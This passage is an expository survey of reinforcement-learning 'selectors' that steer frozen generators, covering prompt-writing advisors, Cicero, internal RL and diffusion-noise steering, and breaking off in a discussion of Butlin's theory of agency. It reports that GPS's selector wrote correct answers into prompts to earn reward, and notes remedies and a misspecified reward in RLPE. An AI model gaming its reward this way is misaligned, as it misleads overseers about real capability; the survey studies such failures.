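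Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a probability of exactly zero is rare. A selector that can write any prompt can also write "repeat the following words" and add the output it needs. The limit then hardly matters, but the selector has to come up with the output itself and no longer benefits from a short search. Choosing from a menu of ten named goals is much easier to learn than writing unrestricted prompts, but it gives the selector less control and leaves the generator to determine most of the output.

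Even when a generative model can produce an output, it can be hard to get that output by choosing the starting vector. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) studied robot generators that kept reaching for a familiar object when told to reach for another, though they were capable of the right movement. Nearly every starting vector led to the same wrong movement. In one model, changing the vector by one unit changed the resulting action by only about a thousandth of a unit per dimension. Gökmen and colleagues therefore adjust the generator's internal activations at every refinement step, which takes a much smaller change. Their system has no selector, because a person or another model supplies the target and no reward is involved. They still derive the same limit for it, because the adjustment multiplies the probability of each movement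 by a finite factor, so a movement with zero probability stays at zero.

### Learning to ask for less

A variation on the prize-or-frog game shows what a selector can add. As before, the prize is worth +1 and the frog −1, and the records leave out where the prize is. In 95% of the recorded rounds, the expert knows where the prize is and opens the right box immediately, for a return of 1. In the other 5%, the expert doesn't know and looks first, which reduces the return by 0.1, then opens the right box, for a return of 0.9. The generator learns these records perfectly and takes a target return as its goal input.

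If the target is 1, the generator opens a box at random, as in the original game, and earns 0 on average. If the target is 0.9, it imitates the experts who looked, because every record with that return begins with a look. Looking gives it the information it needs to open the right box, and it earns 0.9. Without a target, it imitates the whole mixture and earns 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 on average.

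| Target return | Average return in the matching records | Average return when someone sends this target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| none | 0.995 | 0.045 |

Someone who had only the records would ask for 1. A selector that learns from its own trials finds out otherwise. Suppose it can ask for 1 or for 0.9, and at first does each half the time, for an expected return of 0.45. Let a single weight w determine the probability of asking for 0.9, through the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ), so that w starts at 0. The policy gradient is then

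0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.225

Adding this to w raises the probability of choosing 0.9 from 50% to about 56%, and the expected return to 0.50. With further training, the probability approaches 100% and the expected return approaches 0.9.

The selector's values estimate the effects of interventions. It chooses a target without knowing where the prize is, and whoever hides the prize doesn't know which target it will choose. The choice is therefore independent of the prize's location, just as the pill a patient gets in a randomised drug trial is independent of their health. This means the average return after asking for 1 estimates E[R | do(target = 1)], which is 0, whereas in the records E[R | target = 1] is 1. This depends on the selector making its own choices. If it learned instead from old requests, typed by operators who knew things that the log left out, the original error could reappear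 in the selector's values.

The generator's predictions are as wrong as before, and the selector has only learned to avoid the request that leads to the mistake. By contrast, retraining in the padlock experiment by Douglas and colleagues corrected the model's predictions but hardly improved its play.

The example also depends on the 5%. If no recorded expert had ever looked, no target would make the generator look, and the best possible selector would average 0.

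Looking reduces the reward by 0.1 and wins nothing itself, so its value is purely instrumental. The combined system learns to look because doing so increases its net reward. But the selector makes only one choice per round and gets its reward immediately afterwards, so its task is a bandit problem. The generator copied the sequence of looking and then opening from people who understood why looking was worth the penalty.

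### Changing the generator instead

Developers of leading language models now usually apply reinforcement learning to the generator's own weights. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how DeepSeek did this to produce its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek started with a model pretrained on a large body of text, let it write as much as it needed before giving a final answer, and used reward to shape what it wrote. It combined this with supervised training on worked examples.

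If v stands for the generator's weights, the policy gradient for a single output becomes

∇J(v) = E[ R × ∇log p_v(x | s) ]

If the developer trains the generator itself, its probabilities no longer drop out of the training update, so the developer needs access to its weights. Changing those weights also affects outputs unrelated to the task. Ni and colleagues cite the risk of damaging useful pretrained behaviour as one reason to freeze a robot's generator, but *OGPO* (2026) trains the whole of such a generator.

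To limit the damage, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p be the original distribution over outputs and q the new one. Training then maximises

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q, p)

KL(q, p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x) / p(x)) over the outputs of the new model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

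q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(q, q*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only if q equals q*.

Suppose the original model gives the right answer 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, the right answer's weight is 0.1 × e², or 0.74, and the wrong answer's is 0.9, so the probability of the right answer rises to 45%. With β = 0.25 it rises to 86%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. A selector whose best prompt gets the right answer 30% of the time can't do better than 30% in one attempt.

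An output with p(x) = 0 still has zero probability here too. If the original model gives an output once in a million times, then under the formula a large enough reward can make it the usual output. But the model can learn this only if it produces the output during training, which may never happen.

The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, with p(x) as the prior probability and exp(r(x) / β) in place of the evidence. Douglas and colleagues therefore class this kind of training as "control as inference", in which choosing an action amounts to updating a probability distribution on success. The training can still avoid the prize-or-frog error, because the rewards come from outputs that the model produced. Developers sometimes leave out the penalty, as *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) did in experiments on two small models by setting it to zero.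 The best policy is then to produce whatever earns the most reward.

Sometimes a selector could achieve almost everything that training the generator's weights does. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines a language model that can either write out its reasoning before answering or skip this step. Reinforcement learning in the mode without reasoning made the model behave more as it did in the reasoning mode. When the researchers exaggerated the change in the weights, the model began to write the marker that closes a block of reasoning, although it had never opened one. The original model had not done this in any of 1,260 responses in the mode without reasoning. The exaggerated changes raised accuracy to at most 0.72, while the original model scored 0.74 when allowed to reason. A selector that only switched between the two modes could have reached 0.74 without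 changing the generator's weights.

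## Selectors that write prompts: what they do and what was measured

Switching between two modes is about the simplest job a selector could have. Since 2025, several research groups have trained selectors that write goal inputs in ordinary English. These selectors often improve the generator's scores, but a better score could mean either that the selector gave the generator useful directions or that it just gave it the answer.

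### Advice for a model that outsiders can't retrain

Companies such as OpenAI let customers query their leading models but not change the weights. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, therefore train a small open model to write advice for a large closed one. They first released this method, called Advisor Models, in October 2025.

In one of their tasks, the system writes reviews for five named users. Each user has a preferred length, which the request doesn't mention. A user called Matei, for example, wants ten words. The selector, a model with 7 billion weights, reads Matei's name and a request for a review of *Frankenstein*, and writes a few sentences of advice. The generator, GPT-4o mini, receives the request and the advice and writes the review. A program then counts the words and calculates the reward:

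1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)

Before training, the selector invented a preference for detailed analysis and recommended reviews of 500 to 600 words. A 550-word review would earn Matei's system a reward of 0.02. After training, the selector recommended 8 to 10 words, and a nine-word review would earn 0.91.

For each request, the training program has the selector write several pieces of advice, runs the generator on each, and makes the selector more likely to write the advice that scored above the group's average. This is a form of the policy gradient, so it needs only the generator's replies. On new requests, the average reward reached 0.94. With 100 users, listing everyone's preferences in the generator's prompt raised the average reward only from 0.62 to 0.63, while a trained selector raised it to 0.85.

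Asawa and colleagues also tested tasks that need specialised knowledge or many steps. They compared the trained selector with the generator alone, with an untrained selector, and with GEPA, a program that searches for one good prompt by having a language model revise it based on its failures.

| Task | Generator alone | GEPA | Untrained selector | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Kalamang, a language with very few written sources (similarity to a reference translation) | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
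| Calculating taxes (correct answers) | 64.8% | 58.4% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Repairing software (problems solved) | 61.2% | not tested | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Repairing software (average steps) | 19.1 | not tested | 13.7 | 14.4 |

The test sets were small, with only 25 problems in the tax task. Still, the untrained selector is a useful control. It did not improve translation and made the tax answers worse, so the gains came from training on reward, not from adding a second model.

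In the software task, the selector gives new advice after every five steps the generator takes, having read what the generator did and what happened. The reward arrives at the end. It is 0 if the problem remains unsolved, and otherwise

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

A repair in 10 steps earns a reward of 0.875, and one in 30 steps earns 0.625. In one example, the untrained selector wrote out a full repair procedure, including a guess at the fix. The trained selector wrote a single command to search the code for the word "statistics", which has instrumental value because it can help with a repair but doesn't fix anything itself.

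Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the generator control when to call the advisor, but it rarely did. The later system *AdviSD* (2026) also trains a model to advise a frozen one over several turns. In one recorded booking task, the frozen model stayed within the user's budget and passed with advice, but failed without it.

A trained selector's advice brought no significant gain on a set of standard mathematics problems. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the generator having already learned whatever the selector could learn. Developers who can change the generator's weights can do better by training it directly. With a small open generator, advice raised the Kalamang score from 31.2 to 39.0, and direct reinforcement learning raised it to 42.4.

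### Moving a selector to another generator

The advice is in English, so any language model can read it. Asawa and colleagues trained their selectors with cheap generators and then used them with stronger ones without further training. The tax selector, trained with GPT-4.1 mini, raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The software selector cut Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps from 31.7 to 26.3 without reducing the share of problems solved.

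For Kalamang, the gain nearly disappeared. GPT-5 scored 46.2 alone and 47.8 with advice, probably because its own training already covered most of what the selector had learned to supply. For review lengths, advice raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 0.43 to 0.84, short of the 0.94 that the selector achieved with its original model. The selector had learned about both the task and how GPT-4o mini responds to advice.

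### One prompt for a whole task

Running a second model on every request takes a lot of compute. The selector in *RLPE*, from October 2026, instead writes one prompt that the generator uses for every question in a benchmark. The selector, which has 9 billion weights, reads the generator's reasoning and replies from ten attempts, along with the correct answers, and writes a prompt meant to prevent the mistakes it finds. Its reward is the generator's accuracy on those ten questions with the new prompt.

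On the Enigmata puzzles, the trained selector's prompts raised the generator's accuracy from about 35% to 52%. Prompts from two much larger models without this training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, raised it to 45% and 41%. The trained selector also wrote the best prompts for a set of hard reasoning problems, but on block-stacking puzzles Claude Opus 5's prompts did better, 58% to 47%.

This selector transferred to other models less reliably than Advisor Models did. When it was given attempts by a larger model from the same family as the model it was trained with, its prompts raised accuracy on Enigmata by an average of 12 points. For four models from other families, the average change ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.4.

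Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, give their selector an experience buffer. The training program uses it to store the selector's successful prompts with their scores, along with another model's written critiques of the generator's mistakes. The selector reads a sample from the buffer before it writes its next prompt.

On a task of finding errors in bracket sequences, the generator scored 63% with a basic prompt, 79% with GEPA's and 91% with the selector's. The buffer mostly made training faster. Without it, the selector still reached 89% but took 195 training steps instead of 102. Sayana and colleagues got two of their other large gains without the buffer. Scores rose from 53% to 90% on puzzles about who is lying and from 74% to 91% on customer-service tasks for an online shop. Some of their test sets had fewer than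 50 examples.

In the shop tasks, the generator looks up and changes orders over many steps, but the selector writes only the standing instructions. A system can therefore act repeatedly in its environment even though its selector makes only one choice.

### Prompts that contain the answer

*GPS* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025) trains a selector to write a new prompt for every input, including inputs from tasks it has never seen. The selector trained on mathematics, logic and programming. On school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 78.2% with a handwritten prompt to 87.6%. On summaries of chat conversations, which it had not trained on, it raised a score for overlap with human summaries from 32.8 to 40.0. A selector trained specifically on summaries reached 42.5. A small part of GPS's gains comes from a form of voting, in which the system tries several prompts and keeps the output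 that agrees best with the others.

A selector that reads each problem before writing the prompt can try to solve the problem itself. If it succeeds, putting the answer in the prompt is the surest way to earn the reward. Batorski and Swoboda found that their selector did this when nothing discouraged it. In one example, the generator had to label a sentence as subjective or objective, and the selector's prompt included a near copy of that sentence with the correct label.

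They then tested the prompts on 2,000 new mathematics problems, using generators with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights. Leakage did more harm with larger generators. To see why, suppose the selector can solve 40% of the problems and always writes its answer into the prompt, and the generator always copies it. The combined system then scores 40% with any generator, which is better than a generator that would solve 30% alone but worse than one that would solve 70%.

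When the selector's prompt contains the answer, the generator only repeats it. Such a system may be very capable, but it would be a poor example of a generator becoming an agent, because the selector could have sent the answer straight to the environment.

Batorski and Swoboda tried two remedies. In the first, another language model judges whether the prompt contains the solution, and the training program subtracts 1 from the reward if it does. In the second, the program sometimes tests the prompt on different problems from the same task, where a leaked answer is useless. Both reduce leakage, but Batorski and Swoboda concede that the remedies also make the prompts less specific to the input, although specificity was the reason for writing a new prompt each time.

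*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) measures leakage by how much easier the correct answer becomes to predict. A judge model calculates the answer's perplexity before and after the selector rewrites the question. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options at each token. If it falls by more than a set factor, the selector loses part of its reward. If the factor were 5, the selector would be penalized for a fall from 20 to 2 but not for a fall from 20 to 10.

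Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because good advice also makes the right answer more predictable. In one of GPS's training problems, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find the total. The prompt "work out May first" is a hint, while "add 48 and 24" leaves the generator only the addition, even though it doesn't contain the answer, 72.

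Advisor Models has no penalty for leakage, and the trained selector's advice about *Frankenstein* ends with an eleven-word sample review that GPT-4o mini could copy to earn 0.91. In the software example, the selector suggested where to look, and the generator still had to write the repair. In RLPE, the selector sees the answers to the same ten questions that determine its reward, so it has an incentive to leak them. But leakage can't explain RLPE's reported gains, which were measured on different questions.

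### Cicero

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an earlier system that divided the work differently. Meta built it to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. Seven players negotiate privately in pairs, with no obligation to keep their promises, and then all move at once.

Cicero's generator is a language model with 2.7 billion weights, further trained on messages from human games. Its goal input is an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player receiving the message. To teach the generator to use intents, the researchers had another model label each human message with the moves it implied. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with an ally's support, the generator might write a message asking for that support. Experts judged 93% of the generator's messages consistent with Cicero's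 plan, against 83% for a version given the board but not the intent.

A planner chooses the intents. It predicts what the other players will do from the board and the conversations so far, and then picks the move a that maximises

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected value of the move given those predictions, and τ(a) is the probability that a human would make it after the same conversation. The weight λ is only 0.003, so the planner can choose a move that a human probably wouldn't make if it looks clearly better. The planner recalculates the intents whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, so a message can change an ally's reply, which can change the next intent.

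Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games against people in an online league, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero could win most games but concluded that it had not mastered communication and persuasion.

Cicero's planner fits the definition of a selector only loosely. Its estimates of what positions are worth came from reinforcement learning in self-play without conversation, so it never learned from reward which messages help later. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero handled dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

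### One choice or many

| System | When the selector chooses | Do its choices affect its later inputs? | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor Models, most tasks | Once per request | No | Quality of the answer, or fit with a user's preference |
| Advisor Models, software repair | Every five steps | Yes | Solving the problem in few steps |
| *RLPE* | Once per benchmark | No | Accuracy on ten questions |
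| Prompting policies of Sayana and colleagues | Once per task | Only in training, through the buffer | Success on a sample of the task |
| GPS | Once per input | No | Correct answers in the right format, with a penalty for leakage in one version |
| Cicero | After every message | Yes | Results of games against itself |

Most of these selectors thus face a bandit problem, which matters for accounts such as Butlin's that tie agency to learning about instrumental value. The experience buffer is a borderline case because one prompt can influence the next. But training credits each prompt only with its own score, so a failed prompt that led to better ones would get no credit for them. RLPE's selector can also revise its own prompt after seeing the results, but it was not trained to do this, and revising gained it less than 3 points.

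*Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distinction to rank the controllers of image and video generators. A controller that only prepares the generator's input ranks below one that inspects a result and changes its next step. How the controller learned doesn't affect its rank, so a selector that learned from reward to write a single prompt would rank below a hand-written program that checks an image and requests a correction.

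The researchers chose the reward in every system. Usually they took it from a benchmark's scoring rules, but for the reviews they made up the preferences themselves. Cicero's reward came from the rules of Diplomacy, plus a penalty Meta's researchers added for straying too far from human play.

Researchers sometimes reward something they didn't mean to. The RLPE selector trained on a version of the block-stacking puzzles that accepted any valid plan, however long. Its developers noticed this only after training, when they saw that prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 recommended moving every block to the table and starting again. When they switched to a version that accepted only the shortest plans, accuracy fell by 23 points with GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts, 20 with Claude Opus 5's, and 16 with the trained selector's. The selector had never found the strategy of starting again, although it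 was the only one of the three trained on this reward. The two larger models got it from their instructions, which specified that a plan didn't have to be the shortest.

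## Selectors that choose goals inside the model: what they do and what was measured

Long before language models, reinforcement-learning researchers tried dividing a learner into a part that sets goals and a part that pursues them, an approach called hierarchical reinforcement learning. In *feudal* learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1993, managers set subgoals and workers learn to reach them. The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains that the manager chooses subgoals to increase the reward from the environment. In 1999, Sutton and two colleagues published the idea of an *option*, a routine such as walking to a door that runs for many steps and then ends. A high-level policy picks an option, lets it run and picks the next. A selector that sends a generator one goal after another does much the same job as this policy.

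Finding useful subgoals is the hard part. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that if the same reward trains the manager and worker as one network, the manager's goals become internal numbers with no meaning as goals. It therefore gives the worker an extra reward for moving in the direction the manager chose. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), the subgoals are written text, and each is meant to last for several actions. Alternatively, a generator trained to imitate goal-seekers may already contain their subgoals.

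### Goals that nobody labelled

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tested this at Google in two small simulated worlds. One is a 7 by 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, all in new places every episode. Each task is to visit a list of colours in order by moving in four directions. The episode ends after a step onto the wrong colour or after 100 moves. In the other world, a four-legged robot called the "ant" must visit coloured areas on a smaller map. The policy sets the torque on eight joints at each of up to 500 steps, and the episode ends if the ant falls over.

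The researchers first recorded what experts observed and did, but not rewards or goals. For the grid, the expert was a program that calculated the shortest routes. For the ant, it was a separate policy they trained by reinforcement learning, with hints about which way to go and extra reward for following them. The generator learned from these recordings to predict the next action and, in most versions, the next observation.

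The training doesn't label destinations, but a model that infers them can predict the experts' moves better. If an expert needs six steps to reach the red cell, a model that has worked out the destination after two steps can better predict the other four. To find out whether the generator did this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. The grid world has four subgoals, each a pair of colours that the experts always visited one after the other. The probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. Their accuracy improved as they received more of the expert's moves. No probe could be right every time, because an expert's first few steps often fit several destinations.

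A probe can find information that the generator never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. For each subgoal g they trained a matrix U_g, with the generator's weights fixed, and applied it at one layer:

e ← e + U_g e

Here e is the list of 256 activations at that layer. With the matrix for a subgoal switched on, the generator heads for that subgoal and goes around the walls. When the researchers switched on the right matrices in the right order, it completed tasks longer than any in its training, with a high success rate. Changing the activations worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could still decode the goal in the last layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that turning a distant goal into the next small move takes several layers, so a change near the end leaves too few layers to do this.

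### Learning when to change goals

Up to this point, a person had to label the subgoals and say when each one began. Kobayashi and colleagues then added a second network, the *metacontroller*, to learn both without labels. At every step it proposes a code of eight numbers, z̃, and sets a switch β between 0 and 1. The code in force is

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

The old code stays when β is 0, and the new one replaces it when β is 1. Another part of the network turns the code into a matrix U, which changes the generator's activations as before.

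The metacontroller learned by helping the frozen generator predict the experts' actions. In this stage it had access to the whole recording, including the future, because an expert's goal often becomes clear only later. It could therefore have used the codes to pass on each next move, but a penalty on the information in the codes discouraged this. Passing on a destination takes less information, because one code then helps to predict many moves. After training, the switch stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert changed subgoals, although the recordings did not mark those moments.

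The codes carried over to new situations, but not very reliably. The researchers took codes that were active when the ant reached a particular colour and imposed them partway through other episodes. This raised the share of episodes in which the ant reached that colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that no expert had visited in that order, the share rose from 10% to 24%.

### Reward for the choice of goal

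Kobayashi and colleagues used reward only in the last stage. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that used information from the future with a selector, a small one-layer network that reads the generator's activations so far and chooses a code. The generator then acts under that code until the switch triggers a new choice. Reward trains only the selector, and everything else, including the switch, stays fixed. They call this *internal reinforcement learning*, or "internal RL", and present it as a concrete version of Schmidhuber's controller and world model.

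The test task in the grid world has six subgoals in a row, twice as many as the recorded tasks, and none of the five transitions between them occurs in the recordings. The reward is 1 for completing the whole list and 0 otherwise, so the first five subgoals matter only as steps toward finishing it. Each choice also affects where the selector has to choose next, so unlike most selectors that write prompts, this one does not face a bandit problem.

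For comparison, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the generator's own weights, as developers do with language models. Without a selector, the generator completed the test task about once in a million attempts. At that rate, there is a 37% chance that a million episodes contain no successes. This method learned nothing useful within a million episodes, while internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds. The ant's score is relative to that of its expert, which completed the test task only 70% of the time.

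### How choosing goals shrinks the search

The sizes of the tasks explain much of the difference. The ant's torques can take any value, so the table counts only two settings for each joint, which greatly understates the number of possible movements.

| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Options at each step | 4 | 2⁸ = 256 |
| Steps allowed | 100 | 500 |
| Possible sequences of actions | 4¹⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰ | 256⁵⁰⁰, about 10¹²⁰⁴ |
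| Subgoals to choose from | 4 | 4 |
| Subgoals in the test task | 6 | 4 |
| Possible sequences of subgoals | 4⁶ = 4,096 | 4⁴ = 256 |

The grid task is easier than its long action sequences suggest, because many routes solve it and a generator that has imitated experts doesn't move at random. The generator's actual success rate, one in a million, is a fairer baseline. If a selector picked subgoals at random and the generator always reached them, the combined system would succeed once in 4,096 episodes, about 240 times as often.

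The unsteered generator does worse than random choice because it repeats its experts' habits. If it starts with the right subgoal a quarter of the time and always reaches the one it is heading for, succeeding once in a million attempts would mean making each of the five unfamiliar transitions with a probability of about 8%, since 0.25 × 0.08⁵ is roughly one in a million. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it reproduced sequences from its training and did not try new combinations of subgoals.

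Rare successes are a particular problem for this training method because it compares each episode's reward with the batch average, so a batch in which every episode fails provides no learning signal. Internal RL used batches of 1,024 episodes in the grid world. If one episode in 4,096 succeeded, about 22% of these batches would contain a success. If one in a million did, about 0.1% would. The real selector chooses eight numbers rather than one of four menu items, so its starting odds of success were different, but they were the best of all the methods tested.

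Training has to reach a success and also identify which choices led to it. One variant of the selector, which chose a new code at every step, also started with a high success rate but failed to improve. In a successful episode of 80 moves, that variant makes 80 choices that could receive credit, compared with about six for a selector that keeps each goal for several moves. For a simplified case, Kobayashi and colleagues show that the random error in the training signal grows with the number of moves if the credit goes to moves, but not if it goes to a single choice of goal.

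Internal RL also depended on freezing the generator. When the generator and the metacontroller were trained together, the switch usually fired only once, at the very start. A single code then had to cover the whole route, so there were no separate subgoals to reorder. The joint system still met its training objective of predicting the experts, but internal RL with it hardly ever succeeded.

### Choosing the noise

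*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025) describes a method called DSRL, for diffusion steering via reinforcement learning. The DSRL selector chooses the random numbers, or *noise*, from which a robot's generator builds a short block of movement.

In one test, a robot arm had to put a cube in a bowl. A generator trained on ten human demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 practice episodes, in which the selector learned from a reward of 0 or 1, the arm succeeded in 9 of 10. A standard reinforcement-learning method that had the same demonstrations but no generator succeeded in 0 of 10, even with a person correcting it.

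DSRL also improved π0, a general-purpose robot controller with 3.3 billion weights. After 80 practice episodes, π0 switched on a toaster in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 5. It put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 15. Each block of π0's movement consists of 1,600 numbers, a very large space to search from scratch.

One version of DSRL saves practice by exploiting the fact that many noise vectors lead to nearly the same movement. It learns the value of movements from the robot's experience. It then runs the generator on fresh noise vectors, without moving the robot, and gives each vector the value of the movement that comes out:

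Q_noise(s, w) ← Q_movement(s, f(s, w))

Here w is the noise vector, and f(s, w) is the movement the generator makes from w in state s. This halved the practice needed on a simulated assembly task.

A noise vector is a goal input only in a weak sense. It doesn't specify an outcome, and it applies to one block of movement, whereas a code in the grid world stays active until the switch triggers a new one. A person gives the instruction to turn on the toaster, and DSRL's selector chooses among the ways the generator might carry it out.

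### Keeping the noise familiar

During training, the generator receives noise in which each number comes from a bell curve centred on 0. DSRL's selector can choose noise vectors that would almost never occur by chance, and the generator may respond to them with erratic movements. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, observed this in a simulated running task, where DSRL's noise grew larger and its performance fell. They also found that DSRL can make behaviour needlessly uniform. In a toy world with four equally good targets, the generator visited all four without steering but always went to the same one with DSRL.

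Their method draws an ordinary noise vector ε and has the selector add a correction Δ to it:

w = ε + Δ(s, ε), with the average of ‖Δ‖² at most δ

If the corrections exceed the limit δ on average, a penalty on them rises until they shrink. In the toy world, the system kept visiting several targets with limits of 0.01 and 0.05, but only one with a limit of 0.1. Simsir and Oguz trained selectors in simulation and then used them on a physical robot arm. With them, the arm moved a cube in 33 of 40 attempts, up from 18, and hung up a mug in 17 of 20, up from 11.

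A simpler remedy is to keep every number in the noise between −3 and 3, as Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) did in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* for a robot that moves through crowds. They penalised the robot for passing pedestrians on the wrong side. In simulation it learned to keep left or right as required, and it still reached its destination about as often as before. With a slower physical robot and virtual pedestrians, the total reward improved less than with another method that corrects the movements directly. Nagahisa and colleagues think the lower speed left the generator with fewer distinct movements to choose from. The other method led to longer journeys, however, and under the keep-left rule the robot failed to arrive safely much more often.

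The problem is worst for very large generators. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) studied controllers at NVIDIA that generate a predicted video of the scene along with the robot's movements. The video noise for one controller is a vector of 506,880 random numbers. Vectors of this size vary in magnitude by only about 0.1%, so the generator was not trained on noticeably larger or smaller ones. The controller failed when the magnitude was more than 5% off. DSRL produced vectors with 0.003 times the usual magnitude, and the controller never succeeded with them.

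In LoRN, the selector sets only a few numbers, which determine how to mix a fixed set of random noise patterns. The mixture gives a direction d, a vector of length 1. A program blends it with fresh noise:

z = √(1 − s²) ε + s √N d

N is the number of entries in the vector, and s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the steering. The two parts contribute (1 − s²)N and s²N to the average squared length, so the total is N whatever the selector chooses.

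If a share p of all noise vectors would improve the robot's behaviour in some situation, r random patterns all miss that share with probability (1 − p)^r. With p at 10% and 32 patterns, this is about 3%. For a given p, the probability doesn't depend on the vector's length, so a few random patterns could be enough to steer half a million numbers. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, steering the video noise in this way raised the success rate by 26.2 percentage points, whereas DSRL raised it by 7.1 points by steering the movement noise.

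### Where the skill came from

The experiment with hand-switched matrices shows that Kobayashi and colleagues' generator could reach every subgoal before any selector existed. It had learned to do this by imitating experts that were pursuing those subgoals. The ant's expert had learned from reward, so the generator's ability to walk came indirectly from reinforcement learning. Nagahisa and colleagues' generator also imitates three policies trained by reinforcement learning, while the arm that put the cube in the bowl imitates people.

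The grid-world selector learned much less than this from reward. The test task goes through the four subgoals in a fixed order, then repeats the first two. The walls and colours move, but the generator handles these changes, so the selector only has to learn which subgoal comes first and which follows each of the four. Someone who already knew the order could have written this rule in one line. But the selector discovered it from a single score at the end of each episode, which reinforcement learning on the generator's own weights failed to do.

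The robot experiments also suggest that a selector depends heavily on what its generator can already do. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a generator trained on very narrow data may offer too few options, and that there is no clear way to predict how much steering will help. *OGPO* compares DSRL with retraining the whole controller. DSRL did poorly on simulated kitchen tasks, where the original controller was weak, and on high-precision tasks.

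Some of DSRL's failures may come from unfamiliar noise rather than a lack of ability in the generator. *OGPO* lists a set of simulated robot-hand tasks among those where steering struggles. On the same set, Simsir and Oguz's method, which limits how far it corrects the noise, did better overall than DSRL and the other methods they compared it with. The two studies started from different controllers, so the comparison is rough.

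The evidence for internal RL is narrower because it comes from two worlds that the researchers built out of reusable subgoals. Each world has only four subgoals, and each test used only one order of subgoals. The metacontroller also needed clean recordings, although the generator could learn from experts that sometimes moved at random. For every method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the best final results, including those for the stage without reward. They caution that the large advantage over other methods may partly come from these controlled conditions, and they suggest testing reasoning in language models next. A written argument may not divide into a few recurring subgoals as neatly as a walk between coloured cells does.

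## Whether the way a system learned makes it an agent

The grid-world selector learned a rule that a programmer could have written in one line. A selector programmed with that rule would make the same choices as the learned one does after training. Some philosophers would still call only the learned selector an agent, because they think agency depends partly on how a system came to behave as it does. Butlin defends a view of this kind and works out what it implies for a range of machine-learning systems.

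### From red pellets to pandas

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. For Dretske, an output of type B is an action if it comes about in the following way:

1. The system has a type of internal state, R, that correlates with some feature E of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

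Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds the pellets tasty, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would have brought no more food than pecking at any other time, and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

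Butlin objects that AlexNet, the image classifier, meets the same conditions. Pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity in the network. Because that pattern correlates with pandas, training keeps the weights that lead from it to the label "panda". By Dretske's standard, AlexNet performs an action every time it labels a picture. Butlin finds this implausible because AlexNet doesn't pursue any goal and only has the function of sorting pictures, as the heart has the function of pumping blood.

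A follower of Dretske could reply that AlexNet is a very limited agent, and Butlin has no proof that it isn't. But then spam filters and translation programs would be agents too. So would the generator before anyone added a selector, since next-token training meets Dretske's conditions just as well.

### The instrumental view

Butlin keeps the requirement of learning and adds a requirement about what the learning responds to. On the *instrumental view*, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

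1. It produces at least some outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, and does so because of a process that includes learning.
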